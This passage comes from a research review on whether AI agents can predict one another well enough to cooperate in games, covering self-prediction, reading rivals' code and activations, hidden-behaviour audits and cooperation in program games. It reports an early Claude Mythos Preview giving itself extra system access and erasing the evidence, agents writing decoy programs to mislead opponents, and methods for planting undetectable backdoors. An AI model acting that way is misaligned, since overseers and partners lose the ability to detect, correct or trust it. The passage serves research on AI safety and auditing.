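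The best forecast assumed that the target would behave like the average of the other models, and it didn't use a language model to make the prediction. Measured rates contain some random error, so even a perfect forecaster would score below 1. The average of the other models typically reached 69 percent of the highest achievable score, compared with 34 percent for the outside model.

Correlations are hard to compare with the accuracy an agent needs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As a rough guide, suppose forecasts and true rates both follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.53, a forecaster would be right about 68 percent of the time about whether a situation brings out more or less of a behavior than usual. With a correlation of 0.28, this falls to 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Cooperation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 required forecasts of single choices that were right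 about 71 percent of the time. The tasks differ, but neither correlation suggests that forecasts are more accurate than cooperation requires.

The averages also combine very different results for different behaviors. Other models' behavior predicted cheating on tasks very well, with a correlation of 0.89, because most models cheat in the same situations. It was much less useful in two evaluations of whether agents follow the policies they have been given, with correlations of −0.09 and 0.38. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 10 percent of the measurable variation in cheating is specific to the individual model, compared with as much as 97 percent in the policy evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were similarly uneven, reaching 0.66 for lying under pressure but only −0.12 and 0.22 for the policy evaluations.

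A forecaster can guess fairly well which situations will make a rival model more likely to defect, because they have the same effect on most models. It is much worse at predicting whether a particular rival will behave unusually, which an agent may need to know when deciding whether to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations play competitive games in similar ways but differ in how much they cooperate. If so, the average model's behavior is a poor guide to whether a particular rival will keep its side of a bargain.

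Asking a rival to predict its own behavior helps even less. Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would abandon a correct answer 0 percent of the time in every subject. Models also predicted that they would engage in harmful behaviors about 15 percentage points less often than a capable AI agent in general. Their self-descriptions added no detectable information beyond the average behavior of other models. These models had little obvious reason to mislead anyone, but a rival that hopes to exploit a cooperator does have a reason to.

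### Do models predict themselves better than others do?

A model might be able to predict what a copy of itself would do by working out what it would do in the copy's place. This works only if models can predict their own behavior, and researchers disagree about whether they can.

The claim that models have special access to their own behavior comes from Binder and colleagues in 2024. They trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be. Each model predicted its own replies better than a different model trained on the same facts did.

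Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out another possible explanation, which is that the second model may have been too different from the first to imitate it well. They therefore compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured which sentence in a pair each model's probabilities favored, then asked the model which was better English.

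If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's match with itself fits this pattern because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. By this account, models best predict other models that resemble them.

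Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find that models without any special training generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. In one task, a model had to name a particular word among the first ten of its own reply before writing it. The models' accuracy ranged from 38 to 60 percent. In another, a model had to predict, without reasoning step by step, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it did reason that way. But the study compared self-prediction with the average for other models, not with prediction by a nearly identical model, so Song and colleagues' objection to the 2024 result applies here too.

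Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model might be able to predict the second word of its reply because that word depends on a computation the model may already be carrying out when it reads the prompt. It might fail to predict how often it lies across hundreds of situations because that rate isn't part of any single computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models' access to their own internal states is unreliable even within one computation. When the experimenter inserted a concept into their internal activity, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it only about 20 percent of the time.

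In a game against an exact copy, a model only has to predict one choice in response to one prompt. Predicting how a copy will behave over a long partnership takes a broader ability, and the evidence that models have it is much weaker.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models got better at forecasting their own behavior on the kinds of questions in the training. But the training also changed how they behaved, so each model's forecasts partly described an earlier version of itself.

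### Are more capable models easier to predict?

More capable models could be harder to predict because they can think of more options, or easier because they choose more consistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found evidence that more capable models do choose more consistently.

Researchers gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions that all depended on the same unknown fact. A model might have to state the probability that a patient has kidney disease, decide whether to test the patient, and accept or refuse a bet on the result.

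Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model that reduced a language model's answers about a case to a single number, its apparent degree of belief. They used this number to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

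The method's predictions for the strongest models remained highly accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two of the three areas and tested it on the third. An observer who knows what a capable model believes and what payoffs it was told to pursue can therefore often work out what it will do.

That is encouraging for cooperation, but the observer in this experiment had unusually good information because it had the model's answers to other questions about the same case. In a negotiation, this would be like questioning the other side about the deal beforehand and getting honest replies. The models here gained nothing by misleading the observer. The observer was a statistical model, so the experiment also doesn't show that one language model can make such predictions about another.

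Copies may not hold the same beliefs either. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change considerably as it reasons, so two copies that start from the same prompt but reason separately could reach different conclusions.

### Playing well without forecasting well

An agent's winnings are a poor measure of how well it predicts its opponent, because it may have found a strategy that works without understanding why. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) therefore scores forecasts and winnings separately. The game is 50 rounds of matching pennies, framed as hide-and-seek, in which the seeker tries to match the hider's choice and the hider tries to avoid a match.

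The opponents were programs, so Xie and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of each move and compare it with a language model's forecast. Some of the programs adapted by modeling how the other player learns.

After one form of training on good moves, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from losing an average of 13.5 points to gaining 2.3 as the seeker against the opponent used in training. Another form, which also had the model write down the opponent's likely strategy and next move, improved its play too. But its forecasts were still worse than always giving each move equal odds, with an average squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

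Training the model directly on the opponent's probabilities worked much better, as long as the model also received a description of the kind of opponent it faced. Its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In a later test, removing this description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reversed part of this increase, but the benefit varied between opponents.

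Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. When it was given the rules an opponent followed, it calculated almost exactly the right probability in 96 percent of cases. In a separate test, telling it the opponent's true beliefs about what GPT-5.4 would do next raised the number of times it picked the best move from 36 to 52 out of 54. But when it had to infer those beliefs from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than making the same guess every time.

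GPT-5.4 was far better at using information about an opponent's internal state than at inferring that state from behavior. It was given the opponent's beliefs in only six matches, against programs much simpler than a language model. Still, the results suggest that access to an opponent's internal state could help a capable agent even when a long record of the opponent's moves doesn't.

Agents can also write convincing but wrong descriptions of their opponents. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three Claude agents play 100 hands of poker per session. Agents that could keep notes between hands described their opponents' habits, predicted their reactions and sometimes considered what the opponents thought of them. Agents without notes did none of this. But when Lin and Hou checked 56 of the descriptions against actual play, only 55 percent were right about the direction in which a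 player differed from the others, which is not reliably better than chance.

The descriptions contained some information, because the agents wrote the strongest ones about players who behaved more unusually. All the players were copies of the same model, so they may have had few lasting differences to discover. A game between different models would better test whether such notes help an agent understand a rival.

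### How errors in the tests can look like strategy

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Pechon-Elkins and Chun found serious faults in their earlier study of 1,855 interactions among seven models, published in March 2026. The software limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which left some models with no room to answer after their reasoning. When a reply came back empty, the software silently entered a fixed move.

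In a game where two players try to say the same word, about 36 percent of the recorded moves came from this fault. The fault also invalidated the study's whole profile of one model, Kimi K2. An agent that learned from such a record would be learning partly from moves its opponent never made.

A second error concerned a bluffing game in which each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The other player can challenge the claim. The original study compared the models with an ideal bluffing rate of 34 percent, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun had calculated that rate for a game with different payoffs. In the equilibrium they found for the game the models played, players holding one of the three lowest numbers bluff two-thirds of the time.

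With these errors corrected, a model's past bluffing rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium theory tested. Bluffing rates ranged from 11 to 73 percent across models. Knowing a particular opponent's habits can therefore help more than assuming that it plays perfectly.

But a model's habits can depend on the wording of the game's instructions. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun changed the wording, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to about 66 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. A forecast based on GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate under one wording would have been badly wrong under the other.

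### Coordinating with a copy

Predicting an opponent's move should be easiest when the opponent is a copy, since both players have the same weights. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in about 53,000 games. In each game, a model played a single round with independent copies of itself, without communicating. The prompt stated that the other players were running the same model.

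The two-player games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, games where both players gain by choosing the same action, and games where both gain by choosing different ones. Sinishaw and colleagues scored the best possible joint payoff as 1 and the worst as −1. A score of 0 meant the players did as well as they would in the least rewarding equilibrium where both use the same strategy.

Two models from leading companies did well in most types of game. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the eleven smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

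These scores are based on the players' total payoff, not directly on whether both cooperate, so two copies could score well even if one was exploiting the other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives the players 6 points in total and mutual defection gives them 2. If one cooperates and the other defects, the total is 5, which earns a score of 0.75.

Several open-weight models did very badly when their copies had to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in some games that reward joint effort, but below −0.5 when the players needed to differ. If two copies reason identically from the same prompt, they make the same choice. If each chose at random between two actions, they would differ half the time.

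The models also struggled in teams. Sinishaw and colleagues had four to six copies play as two teams, but they tested only the open-weight models because the others would have cost too much, so it is unknown whether the leading models would do better. Most of the tested models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark in several types of game when they had two possible actions, and nearly all did worse in nearly every type when they had three.

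### Similarity without prediction

Two copies of a model can also coordinate without predicting each other. If the model always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree, the copies will agree even if neither knows the other exists.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured how often models give the same answer by asking 105 of them for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95 percent for tools. In 28 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80 percent of replies. The models had no reason to match, yet their answers were more uniform than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them.

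Measuring what prediction adds requires a comparison with this natural agreement, which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) provide in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as naming any city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for differing from it. The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer.

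| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |

When rewarded for giving matching answers, copies of a model agreed far more often than people did. But they already had most of this advantage when matching was not rewarded. The reward raised agreement by 14 percentage points among the copies and 17 among people, although the copies had less room to improve.

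Some of the models' improvement came from anticipating the other player. When asked to name any positive number, they chose 1 about 6 percent of the time. When they needed to match the other player, they chose it 79 percent of the time, presumably because it is an obvious choice for both. Other models did not adjust in this way. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave matching answers in 92 or 93 percent of pairs whether matching brought a reward, a loss or neither.

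Similarity is a disadvantage when the players need to choose differently. Parikh found that models that avoid the most popular answer often choose the same second answer. Among condiments other than ketchup, for example, 91 percent of answers were "mustard". A model that avoids the obvious answer may therefore choose the same answer as a copy doing the same thing. Ballestero and colleagues got better results by telling models to list many valid answers and pick one at random, which doesn't require predicting the other player.

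They also tried telling a model that it faced an identical copy, or "another person", which changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. Sinishaw and colleagues describe no comparison group of models that did not know they were playing copies, so the high scores in that study can't show how much the models used this information. Some of the success may come from similar habits or from payoffs that made one choice stand out.

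More reasoning doesn't necessarily help models find a common answer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models agreed more than people did when they just picked an answer. Their lead shrank when they were told to guess another player's choice or coordinate with that player, and people were clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

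Aharon and colleagues varied how much GPT-oss-120B reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, it often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to people also improved coordination, because they all looked for the same kind of answer.

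### Cooperating because the other player is similar

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs some reason to think that its own cooperation makes the other player's more likely. Making the same choice isn't enough, because two copies can do that by both defecting.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether similarity gives models a reason to cooperate. They had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a figure, from 0 to 100 percent, for how similar it was to the other player.

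Six models always defected when the similarity score was 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. In their written reasoning, they increasingly argued that a player who thinks as they do will choose as they do. They often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move.

GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the similarity score was 100 percent, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when the score was 80 percent, but never when it was 100 percent. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models that cooperate at high scores, is told that it is 100 percent similar to GPT-5.4 mini. If both behave as they did in the experiment, Gemini cooperates and gets 0 points, while GPT-5.4 mini defects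 and gets 5.

The score therefore has to be evidence of how the other player will act in this particular game. Kundu and colleagues tested five of the models with scores that supposedly came from different sources, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or an exam. The source made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally recognized that these scores were meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

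Models also rated another model as highly similar to themselves after seeing its answers and explanations, even on a difficult exam where the two models' answers often differed. In the exam condition, with similarity scores based on these ratings, the models gained about 62 percent of what full cooperation would have added over mutual defection. With scores based on the actual agreement between their exam answers, they gained only about 2 percent, because the lower scores led them to defect.

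Some of this cooperation therefore depended on the models overestimating how alike they were and believing what the prompt told them. Sinishaw and colleagues did pair each model with copies of itself, but the models couldn't check this. Outside an experiment, an agent that always defects could also claim to be a copy. Even if an agent truthfully said it ran the same model, a model paired with it wouldn't know its instructions.

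## Can one AI read another's code or weights and tell what it will do?

Language models are good at reading short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each. A model reads one program and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

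The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. The names in a program often reveal its strategy, so the researchers also removed the comments and replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string. o4-mini still got 84 percent right. Reasoning before answering mattered much more for weaker models. Mistral Small was right 40 percent of the time when it had to answer at once and 80 percent when it could reason step by step.

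These scores are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many of the strategies cooperate throughout. If 75 percent of them did, a model that always answered "yes" would score 75 percent.

The models did significantly worse on the 85 strategies that make random choices. Some of those errors are unavoidable. A strategy that defects at random in 5 percent of rounds has about a 60 percent chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so even a reader who understands it perfectly will be wrong about 40 percent of the time.

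o4-mini is well behind current models. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used three newer ones, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to read strategies written in plain English. In this game one player decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it, and can first read the other player's strategy. One strategy, Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it. Each model worked out what nine such strategies would do in all 81 pairings, and any two of the models agreed on 94 to 98 percent of the decisions.

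The models' agreement doesn't show that their readings were accurate, because a model's reading of a strategy determined what the strategy did, leaving no separate behavior to check it against. When two Mirrors meet, the text allows both to share or both to take, and the models chose sharing. Glass attributes that choice to the models, since nothing in the strategy requires it. Still, the result is a big change from a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. According to Glass, attempts to analyze the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

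Reading an opponent's code also helps an agent more than watching it play. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote programs to beat 20 opponents in four games. Depending on the run, they had the opponent's true code, a reconstruction that a model had made by watching the opponent play, or only the rules. All five models won most often with the true code and least often with the rules alone. Weaker models gained the most, because stronger ones found good counter-strategies through play. The opponents were programs of up to a few hundred lines that did not adapt or try to hide anything. The models used what they read to win, so the experiment did not test whether reading code helps agents cooperate.

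### Games between agents that write code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models play program games against each other. In each of ten stages, two agents running Kimi K2 wrote one program each, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage. The new program could also search the text of the opponent's current program while playing.

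The researchers traced whether each program used that text. Programs used it most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Agents increasingly wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves instead, as tit for tat does. The agents were still paying attention to each other, since a model acting as judge found that only about 10 percent of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

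The setup may have encouraged this. Kimi K2 can interpret code well, but it was given only the previous program. The program that played had access to the current one but could only run basic text searches on it, with no language model to interpret the results. The game also lasted ten rounds, so an opponent's moves would soon show whether it cooperates. A one-round game would give agents more reason to keep reading code.

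Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead the opponent where that helped. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead a reader. One of them was playing the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their color. The agent had worked out that its opponent followed a simple, predictable rule, and it planned a program that would calculate the opponent's next move and exploit it. It planned to disguise this with a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move" and a comment describing the code as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program contained neither, so anyone who read it closely could see the calculation.

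Deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the types that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers always took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. These labels describe the agents' instructions, so not everyone in a population of the deceptive type necessarily defects.

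In a smaller experiment, two DeepSeek-V3 agents separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Such a program is a looser version of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten 20-round games. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, and two programs playing tit for tat would do equally well without comparing any code.

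### The program and the agent that wrote it

In all these experiments, the text that a model read completely determined how its opponent played. No model read Kimi K2 itself, only the program it wrote. That program fixed its play for ten rounds, after which it could write a different one.

Reading a submitted program is therefore much easier than reading the agent behind it. It may be enough when the program controls everything that matters, as with the charitable fund that delegates its donation. But a short program can also hand the decision straight back to the agent:

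```
strategy(opponent):
    return language_model("Should I cooperate?", opponent)
```

Anyone can read this program, but predicting its move requires predicting the language model. The model's weights are equivalent to its source code but far harder to read. Llama 3.3 70B, which several of the studies below use, has about 70 billion weights.

Lin and colleagues argue that feeding one network's weights into another would take too much computation, and that it isn't clear how the second network should interpret them, because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders many of the weights but leaves every output the same.

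### What Rice's theorem rules out

There is also a mathematical limit on reading programs. Suppose someone has written a checker that reads any program and always correctly reports whether it will cooperate. Take any other program P and give the checker this one:

```
test_case(opponent):
    run P
    return cooperate
```

The test case cooperates if and only if P eventually finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

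Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none do. It implies that no program can determine in every case whether two programs always behave the same way. CliqueBot would need this ability if it were repaired in the obvious way, by having it cooperate with any program that behaves identically, whatever its wording.

But the theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program and always gives an answer. A method can still be right about most programs, or give no answer when it can't tell. An agent can also write a program that is easy to analyze, so that others can trust it. And if every program has to act by a deadline, a checker can run it until then, so the remaining difficulty is how much computation that takes.

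In practice, language models do well even on the halting problem. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,328 programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each always finishes. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying programs that always finish and 0.97 at identifying those that can run forever. The competition includes only programs with a known answer, so the models weren't tested on programs that nobody has been able to settle.

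GPT-5 was much worse at justifying its answers. When it correctly said that a program could run forever, it gave valid evidence only 41 percent of the time. Performance also fell on longer programs. An agent that acts on its best guess could use a model like this to read other programs, but an agent like DupocBot, which cooperates only when it has a proof, would often defect against programs that the model had judged correctly.

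The main difficulty with neural networks is drawing conclusions about prompts nobody has tried, rather than Rice's theorem. A language model with a limit on the length of its replies always finishes, so anyone who has the weights can run it on a given prompt and see what it does. But if the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to test.

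### Reading a network from the inside

Someone who has a network's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. These numbers mean little to a person, so researchers have trained language models to interpret them.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built reader models that answer questions about another model's activations. They recorded the target model's activations on a prompt and inserted them into the reader's processing alongside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the reader on about a million examples with known answers.

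They tested these readers on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, each target model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The reader named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of analyzing a model's internals. In another, the target followed a hidden instruction, and the reader identified that instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. On two of the three kinds of secret, the readers did at least as well as the best methods that only question the target.

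Each reader is a modified copy of the model it reads, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains. An agent therefore couldn't use a reader made for its own model on a rival from another company. The agent would need the rival's weights to train a new one. Training takes fairly little computing. A reader for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on one high-end chip.

It is harder to tell whether a reader has learned anything from the activations that it couldn't infer from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a reader can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. An agent that already had the conversation would then learn nothing new about how the other model makes decisions.

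In a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, one model describes an activation in English without being asked a question about it. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first model is rewarded when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so it learns to write descriptions that preserve information (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

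Anthropic has used this method to check models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. This helped explain what the model had already done, but a potential partner needs to know what it will do next.

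*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions also include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that ordinary training doesn't make these claims rarer. Bazzani and Mossing substantially reduced the problem by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones.

The most relevant test for cooperation is whether activations help predict what a model would do if its situation changed. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and others tried this in 2026 with several methods, including natural language autoencoders. None predicted whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better methods for reading activations won't help much with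 this kind of prediction. An agent with the weights could instead run the model on the edited prompt.

### Looking for hidden behavior

An agent may not need to predict its partner's every choice if it can find out whether that partner has a hidden tendency to betray. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well one model can find hidden tendencies in another. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

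| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies for the target to finish after a chosen opening | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

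The three best tools all had another model write a wide range of prompts, and none used the target model's internals. Tools that did use them raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, tools that had helped on easier models often made the results worse.

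The tools sometimes found useful evidence that the investigator failed to use, so a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better. But the benchmark also made the task easier, because the investigator had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly suspect a model without one. An agent that refuses to work with anyone it suspects would lose good partners through such mistakes.

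### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Better tools should find more hidden behavior, but they too face a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a network can sometimes hide a trigger in it that no efficient test will reveal.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The network works well on every test the bank runs. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. A network that decides whether to cooperate could have the same flaw, cooperating in every test but defecting when someone has altered the terms of a deal in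 this way.

One of their methods works on any network and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. A tester who can only try inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the change. This guarantee doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights and might notice the extra component.

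Another method does protect against that inspector, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network. Training starts from random numbers. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure but replaces these numbers with ones that only look random and contain a pattern tied to the key. Even with the weights, the training data and the starting numbers, the inspector can't efficiently tell the network from one trained honestly.

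Both guarantees rest on assumptions from cryptography and related fields. The first requires that nobody can forge the signatures. The second requires that certain problems have no fast solution, such as finding a hidden group of points in a large random network that are all connected to each other. Mathematicians haven't proved these assumptions, and a fast enough algorithm would break the guarantees. An inspector with unlimited computing time could find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second method extends to other popular ways of training networks, so their result doesn't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in the weights of a large language model.

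They discuss three possible remedies, none of which requires finding the backdoor:

- **Verify the training.** The trainer proves that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the other side supplied or that both generated together. This takes considerably more computing than ordinary training. It also works only if both sides agree on the procedure in advance, and rival developers usually design their own.
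- **Train the network a little more.** This might disrupt a hidden trigger, but the signature method can survive it. Whether the other method can is an open question.
- **Add random noise to each input.** Small random changes can spoil a trigger that depends on exact details. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the hidden changes can be, and too much noise makes the network useless.

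A backdoor of this kind makes general conclusions about a network, such as "it cooperates with cooperators", unreliable. An agent could still detect the defection by running a copy of its partner on the exact input the partner will receive, because that input has to contain the trigger. Like any faithful simulation, this requires knowing the whole input.

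## Is partial knowledge of the other agent enough?

An agent will rarely get to inspect the weights of another company's agent. It will usually have only partial information, such as the other agent's test results, track record or the name of its model family. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to cover such cases. In their version, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a list of the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but several programs can produce the same one.

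At one extreme, with full access, the belief puts all its probability on the program the opponent submitted, which gives Tennenholtz's program game. At the other, with no access, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Cooperating when enough possible opponents would

A program needs a rule for acting on a belief. Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold, $\alpha$, which they call the program's caution. The program works out what it would do against each possible opponent and cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least $\alpha$. DupocBot cooperates with a known opponent only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, so under this rule it cooperates if the opponents that provably would cooperate have a total probability of at least $\alpha$.

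Suppose player 1 knows only that player 2's program comes from a family of ten and considers each equally likely. Eight of them would cooperate with player 1's program and two always defect, so the share that would cooperate is 0.8. Player 1's program cooperates if $\alpha$ is 0.75 and defects if $\alpha$ is 0.9.

Player 2 can exploit a threshold of 0.75 by choosing which program to submit. All ten programs in the family produce the same belief, so player 1's program cooperates with any of them, and player 2 gets 5 points by submitting a defector but only 3 by submitting a cooperator. DupocBot with full access prevents this because it never cooperates with a defector. The threshold would work well if player 2's program were picked at random from the family, since player 1 would then meet a cooperator eight times out of ten.

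### Changes that the other side cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues call this kind of switch an undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if it can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player likes, whatever the original program and whatever the player learns about its opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The theorem covers equilibria in which each player submits one definite program.

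Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but player 1 could earn more with a different move against the move player 2 makes. Player 1 can then submit a program that looks the same but makes the better move. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move and player 1 earns more, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Each player's move must therefore be a best reply to the other's, so the pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. As with full access, the original game's equilibria in definite moves also remain equilibria when programs play.

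How much an agent knows about another agent matters less than whether that information would reveal a change in the other's behavior. Suppose two players each choose one of ten programs to act for them. Five of the programs cooperate with likely cooperators, and five always defect. Each player learns the developer, size and programming language of the other's program, which narrows the ten possibilities to two, one of each kind. This removes 70 percent of the uncertainty about which program it is, measured as entropy. But either player can still replace a cooperator with the defector that has the same developer, size and language, and the other player won't be able to detect the change.

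Now suppose each player learns only whether the other's program is one of the five defectors. This removes just 30 percent of the uncertainty, but it is enough for cooperation. If a player switches to a defector, the other side learns this and its program defects too, so the player gets 1 point instead of 3.

Knowing an agent's model family is a weak basis for trust because two owners can give the same model opposite instructions. A track record has a similar weakness, because an agent can betray its partner in the next deal without changing its record of earlier ones. The record may still deter betrayal if the agent has future deals to lose, but that is the ordinary incentive of a repeated game.

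### How much access cooperation needed in simulations

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much access agents need to cooperate when switching programs does change the belief. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured access, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. The belief favored programs that behave like the opponent's in one version and programs with similar code in another. The table shows the lowest access level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

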